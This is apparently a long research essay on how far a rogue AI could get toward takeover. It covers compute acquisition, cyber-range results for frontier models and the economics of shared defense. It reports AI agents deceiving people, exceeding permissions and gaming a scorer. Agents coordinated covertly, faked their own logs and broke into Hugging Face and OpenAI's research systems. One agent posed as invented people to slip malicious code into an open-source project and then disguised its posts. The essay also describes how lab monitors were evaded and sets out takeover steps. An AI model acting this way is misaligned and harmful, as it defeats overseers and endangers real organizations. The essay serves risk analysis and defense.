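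The labs may also take a larger share of the world's computing power. In an example from Epoch AI, the two leading developers start with 20 percent and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples. They would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent within five. Even so, everyone else would have almost 12 times as much computing power after two and a half years as at the start. A rogue AI could therefore find more unguarded chips every year and still fall further behind the leading developers.

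This matters less if the labs slow down. Epoch AI notes that AI companies and their suppliers are already spending close to $1 trillion a year on chips and data centers, and that the current pace can't continue for long unless AI speeds up the whole economy. If the labs do slow down, a rogue fleet that was still small could keep growing for some time by finding existing hardware.

### Which steps such a fleet could support

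A fleet of 100,000 chips would be more than enough for the early steps of a takeover. An AI might need only a few clusters to gain footholds, make money or survive a search, and 5 percent of reported email fraud losses would pay for more than 50 clusters. With 187,500 copies, an AI could also run very large campaigns of fraud, recruitment or propaganda, and search a great deal of software for flaws at once.

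Building a better AI would be harder. Epoch AI estimates that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could train dozens of models on the scale of GPT-4 at once, so 100,000 chips in one place might train a few. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and spreading training over hundreds of hidden sites is inefficient because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data. The AI could fine-tune an existing model or give it better tools, the only forms of self-improvement available to the first rogue AIs in the *Rogue Replication Timeline*. To get a model as good as the newest ones, it would probably have to steal one from a lab.

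The steps that require heavy industry are further out of reach. A yearly budget of $1.75 billion is less than 0.2 percent of what the AI industry spends on equipment, and would not pay for control of the chip supply or a robot army that could fight a major power. The fleet could contribute to these steps only indirectly, by helping the AI break into the systems or win over the people that already control factories and weapons.

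Biological weapons are the main exception, because their development is limited by laboratory work rather than by the number of AI copies. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a terrorist group with a small cluster of Agent-2 copies still needs several months to develop a new pathogen, because its equipment is outdated and it can run only a limited number of experiments. A hundred times as many chips would not improve its laboratory, and keeping chips away from rogue AIs would do little to stop a group that needs so few.

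## How well the strongest defenses hold

A rogue AI that could not pay for an army might try to seize control of an existing one by breaking into its computers or deceiving the people who run it. That would be a decisive step, and the AI would probably face some of the best defenders in the world. During 2026, AI models attacked a simulated company with good security, at least one real company, and the research systems of the lab that built them. None of them attacked an army. These attacks are therefore better evidence about whether an AI could beat a leading lab than about whether it could beat a major military.

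### RAND's five security levels

Whether a target is well defended depends on who is attacking it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND described five security levels for AI companies and matched each to the most capable attacker it would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with general computer skills, several days, up to $1,000 |
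| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities | One security specialist, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

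The top level was out of reach in 2024, and Nevo and colleagues thought companies would need a government's help to get there. The levels cover only the theft of model weights, so a lab could protect its weights at level 3 and still run badly protected test servers.

There is little public information about labs' current security, and it consists mostly of stated goals. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a security standard meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. That goal is close to level 3. Also in 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought it implausible that AI companies could keep their information from a superpower, which would rule out level 5 and perhaps level 4. Neither the standard nor their judgment is a measurement of how well any company's defenses worked.

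RAND's scale also depends on skill being expensive. A level 4 operation costs more than a level 2 operation because it employs more and better people. If an AI has the skills of a specialist team but costs only as much as an amateur, an attacker's budget no longer indicates which level of defense would stop it.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can hack by having them attack simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the results for a range called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, from looking around a company's network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps,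 compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

In a 32-step attack, a small improvement at each step greatly raises the chance of finishing. If the steps were independent and equally difficult, a model would need about a 96.3 percent chance of success at each one to finish 3 attempts in 10, and 98.4 percent to finish 6 in 10. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 in 10 a month later, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A low completion rate is therefore little reassurance about the next model, or even the next version of the same model.

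Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs power plants and factories. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April. AISI noted that the model got stuck among ordinary office computers, so the attempt revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed, although it had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. The newer version of Mythos Preview then completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* dates that result to May 13, about five weeks after Anthropic announced the model.

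AISI acknowledges that its ranges were easier targets than many real networks. They had no defenders on duty and no defensive tools, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes the hardest so far. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no weaknesses planted for a model to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its purpose was to test whether a model could find its own way through a network whose security design had been reviewed by experts.

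The simulated network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network has separate sections for general business, network management, and research and development. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on individual machines that detects suspicious activity (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). A model starts with a connection to the network but no account on it. AISI tells it only the goal, which is to get administrator control of the Windows machines in the research section.

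| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to hold for much longer. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses about the hardened services, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen on any of its earlier ranges. The results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking ability.

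The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost less than a fifth of the $1,000 that RAND allows an amateur. The $1 million budget of a level 3 operation would pay for almost 6,000 such runs. Price therefore no longer prevents anyone, human or AI, who can use such a model with its safeguards off from carrying out this kind of attack. The low price doesn't show that Zero Energy was protected only against amateurs, since an amateur working alone would be very unlikely to do the same research.

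### How the test differed from a real attack

AISI disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. This limit matters less for a misaligned AI that has copied its own weights to other machines, because it would have escaped any filters that run separately on the developer's servers. Any reluctance to hack that the model learned in training would be copied with the weights, but a misaligned AI might not have much.

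The models also had an advantage AISI had not intended. According to Zorz, a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without first compromising the outward-facing machines. The test therefore shows that the models could defeat the inner defenses, but not how often they would have gotten through the outer ones.

Several other features made Zero Energy easier to attack than a carefully run company. It lacked software updates from September 2026 onward, and AISI had switched off some Windows protections that did not work well inside the simulation. But the network was in some ways harder to attack than a typical one, because it was small and new. It had no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old equipment that large organizations accumulate. Zero Energy used no cloud services, so organizations that rely on them, as most do, may be easier or harder to attack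 than it was.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably beat this network. If its true success rate were 75 percent, it would have had about a 3 percent chance of succeeding in all twelve. But every run was against the same network, with the same mistake in its router. A different hardened network might not have that mistake, and twelve more runs against Zero Energy would not show how a model would do against one without it.

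The largest gap is that nobody fought back. Zero Energy's automatic protections kept running, but no person or AI investigated alerts, cut off suspicious machines or changed passwords. Speed matters a great deal against a defender who does these things. Suppose, using an invented figure, that staff on watch have a 5 percent chance each hour of noticing an intruder and removing it. The chance of finishing before that happens would be:

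- 11 percent for an attack that takes 42.6 hours;
- 45 percent for one that takes 15.4 hours;
- 76 percent for one that takes 5 hours and 18 minutes.

Capable staff would help a defender little if nobody noticed the attack until the next working day. The defender would do better if each hour of the attack produced more evidence, because its chance of noticing would then rise over time.

AISI may also have underestimated the models. It pointed out that better supporting software, larger budgets or a person steering the model could all improve the results. A rogue AI might have the better software and the larger budget.

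### FrontierCyber and fully hardened targets

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware instead of a simulated company. Its FrontierCyber suite, described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, contains 226 challenges, which Irregular sorts by how hard it expects them to be. Each challenge has a definite goal and no planted weakness. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

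| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These labels are only a rough guide, since both models did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. But neither solved any Elite challenge, and Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

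The model did find several previously unknown flaws in widely used products. One, in a popular database system, would let an attacker who could reach the server over a network run commands on it. Another was in the part of a common browser that runs code from websites. Irregular had turned off the barrier that normally confines such code, so an attacker would need a second flaw to get past the barrier and take over an ordinary user's browser. Counting a hardened product's flaws can therefore make it look much easier to break than it is.

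GPT-6 Astra may have failed on the Elite challenges after succeeding on Zero Energy because a single product can be harder to break into than a company network. A network has many machines, accounts and services, and an intruder needs only one path through them, so even a well-designed network can have a weak point. A single product may offer far fewer paths, and its makers can concentrate on closing them. Another possible explanation is that Irregular chose harder targets than AISI did. Irregular's results do not cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved Zero Energy in less than half the time.

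Another of Irregular's results is more encouraging for defenders. On tasks that required avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52 percent of the time, barely more than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 51 percent. On long, realistic attack scenarios, the success rate rose from 27 percent for Sol to 59 percent for Astra. Models may be improving faster at breaking in than at staying hidden, which would help only organizations that watch their networks closely.

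### The break-in at Hugging Face

An attacker that cannot beat a strong defender directly may be able to go through a company or person the defender relies on. In July 2026 agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face because they believed it held information that would help them do well on an OpenAI test.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible because of errors in the test. Wijk found in METR's investigation that agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave each other messages through a shared system. One of them set up a message board on July 8, and about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

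Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had gotten them, so they then spent most of their effort trying to fool this check. One agent gave tasks to many others and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the rest. The agents also found a way to make parts of their own activity logs show commands they had not run, although METR saw this only on a small scale.

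The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11. About 700 agents joined it, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never installed the check the agents were trying to get around, so they could have passed with the answers they already had.

Hugging Face failed to keep the agents out, but it noticed the intrusion within days and stopped them before they did much damage. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected and analyzed the intrusion largely with its own AI. The agents had gotten into a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the models it offers to the public.

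OpenAI did worse, although it was probably the better-resourced defender. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concluded that safeguards it already used on its public products would have flagged the agents' behavior as unsafe, but it had not applied them in its own research systems. An organization with strong defenses against outsiders can therefore still be vulnerable to its own agents.

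Agents also compromised OpenAI itself. On July 19, five agents used what others had already achieved to run commands on the company's research computers, according to OpenAI's account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). They changed the settings of their evaluation and obtained the private code that graded them. This is the clearest case so far of AI agents defeating a frontier lab's defenses, but they started with jobs on the lab's own network and took grading code, not model weights. METR's investigation did not cover this episode.

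### Attacks through software suppliers

A supply-chain attack reaches a target through software or services the target already trusts. A company with strong security may check every connection to its network and still install free software that volunteers maintain in their spare time.

A company that uses code from hundreds of outside projects relies first on the maintainers of those projects, whom it does not employ, to keep harmful code out. Even if an AI had only a small chance of slipping something harmful into any one project, it could still be likely to succeed in at least one of them. The company could then test the code before using it, or limit what the code can do once installed.

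AISI saw a model try something like this without being told to. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

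The most serious case was an attempt to add malicious code to an open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, then posed as several invented people to press one of them to accept the code. When someone confronted it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

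A human maintainer recognized the code as malicious and refused it. AISI found no real harm from any of the 19 actions, but warned that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being careful, with no technical barrier that would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. The behavior began on July 25. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI could not establish whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

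Gooding reports similar attempts by a later model in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing passwords and keys that people had left exposed. These incidents are therefore better evidence of carelessness at the periphery of strong organizations than of how well their best defenses perform. But an AI trying to beat a strong organization would look for such carelessness.

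### An AI that starts inside a lab

A misaligned AI would start inside the defenses of the lab that built it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, found that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments at four leading companies. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored them. METR then judged whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment and keep it running.

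METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that when progress was easy to check, as in searching for software flaws, AI agents could complete projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy, at staying hidden, and at predicting what an opponent would do. A rogue deployment would need all three skills if the company started looking for it.

The evidence on motive was also mixed. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete the task, or to appear to have completed it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme actions to gain lasting power. The agents that attacked Hugging Face two months later went to extraordinary lengths to get a test score, not to gain lasting power.

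To test whether a misaligned AI would have the opportunity to evade monitoring, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic and played the part of one. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort, but planned the attacks in private notes. Monitors that could read those notes would have caught the researcher almost at once. An AI model's written reasoning is equivalent to these notes. METR found that the most advanced models still had to reason in words to solve hard problems, and concluded that beating the monitors would be very hard for them. This protection would disappear if future models could plan without writing anything down, or if they learned to write reasoning that misled the monitors.

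METR judged that agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

These limits on what agents could do apply when a company already suspects something. In July, 1,200 agents organized themselves for days inside OpenAI, one of the four companies METR had assessed, and OpenAI missed the early signs. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, and most didn't try to keep running after their assignments ended. Activity on the board fell as their runs ended. The incident is good evidence that a lab can fail to notice a large group of misbehaving agents, but it doesn't show that such a group could survive once the lab was trying to remove it.

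The arrangement with the companies limited what METR could report. Any of them could have withdrawn at any point without the public learning of it, which would have let a company hide something embarrassing. They could also remove private information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions, but it left out some unflattering claims that were not central to them and that it could not firmly support.

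The bigger problem with METR's findings is their age. The assessment ended on March 16, 2026, before AISI had seen any model finish The Last Ones. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months and planned to repeat the assessment late in the year. Defenses have also changed. OpenAI says that for GPT-6 Astra, it monitors everything its agents do, including their reasoning, and keeps new models out of internal use until they pass an alignment evaluation. METR's conclusion that strong defenders could shut down a rogue deployment was well supported in March, but whether it still holds depends on whether monitoring has improved as fast as the models.

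### Alert defenders, isolated systems and physical force

None of these tests set a model against skilled people who were expecting an attack and could respond to it. AISI said in April that it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Zero Energy has some automatic monitoring but no response.

The real incidents fill part of this gap. People at Hugging Face, at AISI and in one open-source project noticed what agents were doing and stopped them. But those agents were trying to pass tests, and most did not need to stay hidden. An AI preparing a takeover would have more reason to move slowly, avoid unusual traffic and give up on a target that seemed suspicious. These successes also predate the release of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

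Alert defenders can use AI too, but Martin reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in September that they cannot yet use it as freely as attackers. An attacker can let an agent try things on someone else's network and accept many failures, but a defender who lets an agent shut down machines has to worry that it will shut down the wrong ones. An organization preparing for a takeover attempt might accept that risk, while a hospital or a bank on an ordinary day might not.

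The tests also leave out isolated military systems. The most sensitive command networks have no connection to the internet, so a model that can only send data over a network cannot begin an attack on one. The Stuxnet worm did reach Iranian nuclear equipment that was cut off from the internet, probably carried in on a portable drive, but that operation needed detailed knowledge of the site and people or suppliers who could get something inside. A rogue AI would have to recruit or deceive such people, so its skill at persuasion might matter more than its skill at finding software flaws. AISI's incident shows that a model may attempt this kind of deception, though that attempt failed against one careful volunteer who had none of the training or background checks that people near such systems usually have.

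Getting into a command network would also give the AI only limited power over an army. On Zero Energy, a model won by gaining administrator control of one group of computers. An AI that had done the same to an army's computers would still have to stop officers from noticing false orders, switching to radios or telephones, and sending soldiers to disconnect the equipment. To use the army's weapons, it would usually need people to load, fuel or arm them. An AI could disable a military for a few hours in this way and still lose, because its data centers have fixed locations and soldiers could reach them.

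Physical force also protects labs. A company that has lost control of its network can cut the power to its buildings, and a government can do it if the company refuses. A break-in that let a frontier model copy its weights elsewhere would weaken this protection more than one that only disrupted the lab. No agent in these tests or incidents is known to have taken a frontier lab's weights. The agents that ran commands on OpenAI's research computers came closest, but how close depends on what protected the weights from those computers, and grading code may be much easier to reach than weights.

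## Whether strong defenders can protect weak ones

A lab or government that can defend itself against a capable AI may also be able to defend organizations that can't defend themselves. The AI would then find fewer easy targets, and uneven security across organizations would matter less. Strong defenders already protect weak ones in several ways, but this protection tends to fail where the weak defender has to act itself or the strong one has no right to act.

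### Patches that reach every customer

A software maker can protect millions of users by fixing a flaw once. In August 2026 a researcher at the security company Calif, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found serious flaws in PHP, which is used by as many as 70 percent of the world's websites. OpenAI paid for the audit (McMillan, *AI Just Found a Bug*, Wall Street Journal, 2026). This is close to best-shot defense, because one rich company paid for a discovery that helped every PHP user.

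Attackers started trying to use the flaws on October 17, four days before the patches came out on October 21, and mass activity began shortly after the release (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, 2026). A patch also helps attackers, who can study it to learn what was wrong with the old version. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Google has found hackers using language models to do this.

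Users of PHP 8.1 and older versions got no official patch, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*. The security commentator Adrian Sanabria pointed out that old home routers and office equipment also run PHP, although he considered them low risk if untrusted networks could not reach them. Few people know that a 12-year-old router needs an update, and its maker may no longer provide updates.

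A week after the release, Sanabria had seen no evidence of a breach through these flaws. He called this luck, because the flaws were very hard to exploit and the two companies that had apparently managed it kept their methods private. The episode shows that a patch can arrive in time, but the next flaw may be easier to exploit.

Hurried patching can also break things. On November 17 an internal network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified communication went down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up," while the agency cited routine maintenance. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that PHP repairs caused other limited outages. Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration also had outages that month, but there is no evidence that these were connected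 or caused by hurried patching.

How quickly a defender should install a patch depends on how quickly attackers move. Suppose installing a patch at once has a 2 percent chance of taking a system down, and a week of testing lowers this to 0.5 percent. If each unpatched day carries a 0.1 percent risk of a break-in, testing first is safer, with a total risk of about 1.2 percent compared with 2 percent for patching at once. If AI raises the daily risk to 0.5 percent, the total with testing is about 4 percent, and patching at once is safer even though it is more likely to take the system down. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers old flaws in quick succession. However good the patches are, a hospital with two technicians will find it much harder to keep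 up with them than a bank.

### Checks on customers

Cloud companies can protect others by refusing to rent chips to customers who will not prove their identity. A rogue AI that needs only a few machines can still rent them if even one seller does not check. But if it needs many, checks by the five companies that own most of the world's AI chips would help even if smaller sellers did nothing. These checks do not stop an AI that uses an honest customer's stolen password, or one whose human allies own the machines.

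Companies that sell access to AI models can also watch what customers do and close their accounts. They can't do this for a model whose weights have been published. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that anyone can then remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody monitors them. Illegal resellers also get around the checks by selling access to buyers the developers would refuse.

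### Takedowns and shared warnings

Police can sometimes clean up computers whose owners never noticed a problem. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a network of hijacked computers. They used those servers to distribute an update that removed the malicious program from infected machines around the world, though Emotet returned that November. The operation worked because the infected machines took instructions from servers that police could seize. If copies of an AI made their own decisions, they would not need such servers, and police would have to find each copy separately. Police would also need help from every country where copies were running, including any that had chosen to shelter them.

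Organizations can also warn one another. If an AI attacks 100 companies at a rate of one a day, and each victim has a 10 percent chance of noticing, the AI will get into about ten on average before one notices and warns the rest. That warning can protect the other 90, even if they are careless. But it comes too late if the AI attacks all 100 in the same hour, and it is of little use if the AI changes its methods for each victim or the companies that receive it do nothing.

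Current attacks are fairly easy to notice. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC describes the activity of AI hacking tools as noisy but warns that future tools might do more to stay hidden.

### What the law would let a defensive AI do

A defender might want to use its own AI to hunt a hostile one across other people's computers. The forum post that introduced the single domain theorem argues that the law would often forbid this, because whoever owns the defensive AI is responsible for what it does. The post sorts defensive AIs into five kinds, based on the type of organization each would resemble.

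| Kind of defensive AI | What it could do | Where it would have to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Private security company | Defend its clients' systems | It would have few legal options on anyone else's |
| Police | Act against an AI that breaks the law | It could act only after a crime and within its own country |
| Army | Act abroad | It could not usually act against its own citizens, and other states might treat its actions as war |
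| Security service | Act in secret, at home or abroad | Discovery could escalate a conflict |
| Sovereign, an AI that performs the functions of a state | Anything the constitution allows | It might need its own democratic mandate if it did not answer to political leaders |

Whether a strong defender can protect weak ones depends largely on whether the hostile AI's owner cooperates. An owner who agrees that the AI is dangerous can let a defender shut it down. But some owners might want their AI to take over, and others might not believe that it could. The defender would then probably need police powers, which would apply only if the AI had broken a law, and an AI that gained power entirely through persuasion might never do so.

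The post treats these limits as fairly firm, because the public would object to a powerful AI that ignored the law, and because looser rules could be dangerous in themselves. It may overstate how much the limits would matter in an emergency. In the Emotet operation, police used servers they controlled to send an update to infected computers in many countries without asking the owners. Governments can also pass emergency laws, though perhaps not within the days or weeks a fast attack would allow. Obeying the law also has advantages, since a lawful defender can openly raise money, hire staff and ask the authorities for help.

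### Who pays for protection

Even a defender with the ability and the legal right to protect others needs a reason to pay for it. Varian worked out who would pay if everyone decided for themselves. In his model, defender i gains vᵢ if the shared system works, and each unit of its effort xᵢ costs it cᵢ. If P is the probability that the system works, the defender's payoff is

P · vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ.

Each extra unit of effort raises P by less than the one before, so every defender reaches a point where more protection is not worth its cost. This point is higher for defenders with a higher ratio of benefit to cost, vᵢ/cᵢ.

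Under total-effort defense, the defender with the highest ratio makes all the effort. It continues until it has as much protection as it wants, which is more than any other defender would work to get, so the others free-ride and contribute nothing. Under weakest-link defense, effort above the lowest level adds no protection, so the defender with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone, however much effort the others would have been willing to make.

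Suppose the probability that the system works is P = 1 − e⁻ˣ, where x is the sum of the efforts under total effort and the smallest effort under the weakest-link rule. A lab gains 100 if the system works, a small cloud provider gains 5, and each unit of effort costs either of them 1. More effort is then worthwhile for the lab until P reaches 99 percent, and for the provider until P reaches 80 percent. Under total effort, the lab raises P to 99 percent by itself and the provider contributes nothing. Under the weakest-link rule, both stop at 80 percent.

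Varian did not discuss subsidies, but his results imply that they would work differently in the two cases. If the lab paid nine tenths of the provider's costs under the weakest-link rule, the provider would want 98 percent protection. The lab would have a selfish reason to help, because its payoff, after the costs of its own effort and the subsidy, would rise from about 78 to 91. Under total effort, the same offer would achieve nothing, because the provider would still want less protection than the lab already supplies for free.

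In a weakest-target attack, a subsidy to one careless owner may only send the attacker to the next one. Subsidies have to reach enough owners that the rest do not hold what the attacker needs. In the earlier example of five owners of computing power, an AI with a strength of 3 could take 5 percent of the total from the two weakest. Raising both owners' defenses to level 4 would leave the AI with nothing to take. The same money would not directly help prevent a decisive step, because the AI has to beat the strongest owner to take that step.

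Besides money, low expectations can be an obstacle under the weakest-link rule. If each defender expects the others to do little, none gains by doing more, and the group can get stuck well below the level of security that even its least interested member wants. Varian showed that this problem disappears if defenders act in turn and can see what the others have done. A strong defender could therefore help just by improving its own security first and letting others check that it had.

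Varian also considered penalties. Under total effort, the best policy is to fine the party that can reduce the risk most cheaply, by the amount that others lose when the system fails. Under the weakest-link rule, making one party compensate the other for every failure does not work in general, because a defender who expects full compensation has no reason to protect itself. Varian recommends a negligence rule, in which a court sets a standard of care and only those who fall short of it pay. Such rules could make cloud companies more careful about whom they rent to. But no court could collect damages after a takeover, so the rules would have to punish lesser failures.

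Varian's model of an attacker and a defender suggests why weak defenders may need more help as AI improves. The outcome depends on which side has lower costs relative to what it has at stake. If the defender does, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If the attacker does, it keeps pressing and the defender has to do everything it can. Cheap AI labor could lower attackers' costs enough to shift many small organizations from the first situation to the second, even if their own security doesn't change.

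### A subsidy in practice

The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes something close to a subsidy. For a month, the government gave teams from nine government organizations access to frontier AI models and help from security specialists. The teams searched code that the government had already made public and reported 407 findings. One flaw would have let an outsider use a specially written comment to run commands on a machine used to build an important public service. The teams fixed every critical weakness and saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

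The AI models cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding. That excludes the time people spent checking the results, and the agents reported possible flaws much faster than people could check them. The government noted that finding flaws isn't the same as fixing them. Similar programs elsewhere would therefore need to pay for skilled staff as well as AI. The trial also provides little evidence about old internal systems, which may be in worse condition than code written for publication. The government plans to include private code in the next phase.

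Weak defenders do not always accept help. Woollacott (2026) writes in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* that operators of critical infrastructure in Britain need to use the support available and invest much more. According to the NCSC's *Cyber chief*, "tech on the cheap" leaves organizations exposed. Varian's results suggest this is hard to change because the organizations that gain least from better security are also the least likely to spend time on free help.

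### Waiting for attacks and fixing what they hit

Some organizations that spend little on security may be making a sensible choice. Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore explained why in their 2009 paper *The Iterated Weakest Link*. They modeled a defender who has many weak points and does not know which is easiest to attack. In each round, the attacker attacks the easiest unprotected one. The defender sees which point was attacked and protects it, so the attacker must move to a harder one. The attacks end when the remaining weak points would cost more to exploit than they would yield.

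If a defender has 20 weak points that each cost $10,000 to protect, protecting them all in advance costs $200,000. If only three are worth attacking and each successful attack costs the defender $30,000, waiting for attacks to reveal those three and then repairing them costs $120,000. A defender who knew the three points beforehand could protect them for $30,000, so waiting makes sense only because the defender is uncertain which points will be attacked. AI models that search code cheaply, as in the British trial, reduce this uncertainty and make it more attractive to fix problems in advance.

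Waiting also works only if the defender can recover from each attack. If every attack had a 1 percent chance of causing a permanent loss of $10 million, the expected cost of waiting would rise by $300,000, to $420,000. A takeover is worse than an expensive loss because the defender has no later chance to apply what it learned. The theft of a lab's model weights is also partly irreversible, since the lab can fix the vulnerability afterward but can't recover the stolen copy.

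The defender must also notice the attack. If each breach costs $30,000 a month until someone discovers it, waiting for an attack costs more than protecting everything when discovery takes two months or more. An AI trying to keep undetected access might do no visible damage, so the defender would never learn which point to fix.

Böhme and Moore's attacker uses a weak point as soon as it is profitable. A patient AI could instead collect ways into many systems and use them all on the same day, so defenders would have no early attacks to learn from. Learning from attacks can therefore work well against fraud and theft, which an AI might use to gather resources, but fail completely against the final stage of a takeover.

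### How long weak defenders have

Strong defenders usually get new AI models first. Weak defenders benefit if strong ones can use those models to fix widely shared software before attackers have anything comparable. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On narrow tasks, the June 2026 model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it did only as well as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks.

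A stronger open model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, followed within weeks. It completed a simulated attack called The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading closed models. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and could not turn any of 41 browser flaws into full control of the program, which the best models did for about 20. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also suggests that the gap may be shrinking on some long tasks, though the strongest closed models remain more reliable.

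Four to seven months is a short time to get millions of people to install a repair. In the PHP case, about two months passed between the audit and the patches, and during that time most site owners did not know they had something to fix. Those four to seven months help only against attackers who have to wait for open models. A misaligned frontier model that escaped would have frontier skills from the start, so weak defenders would not have that time to prepare.

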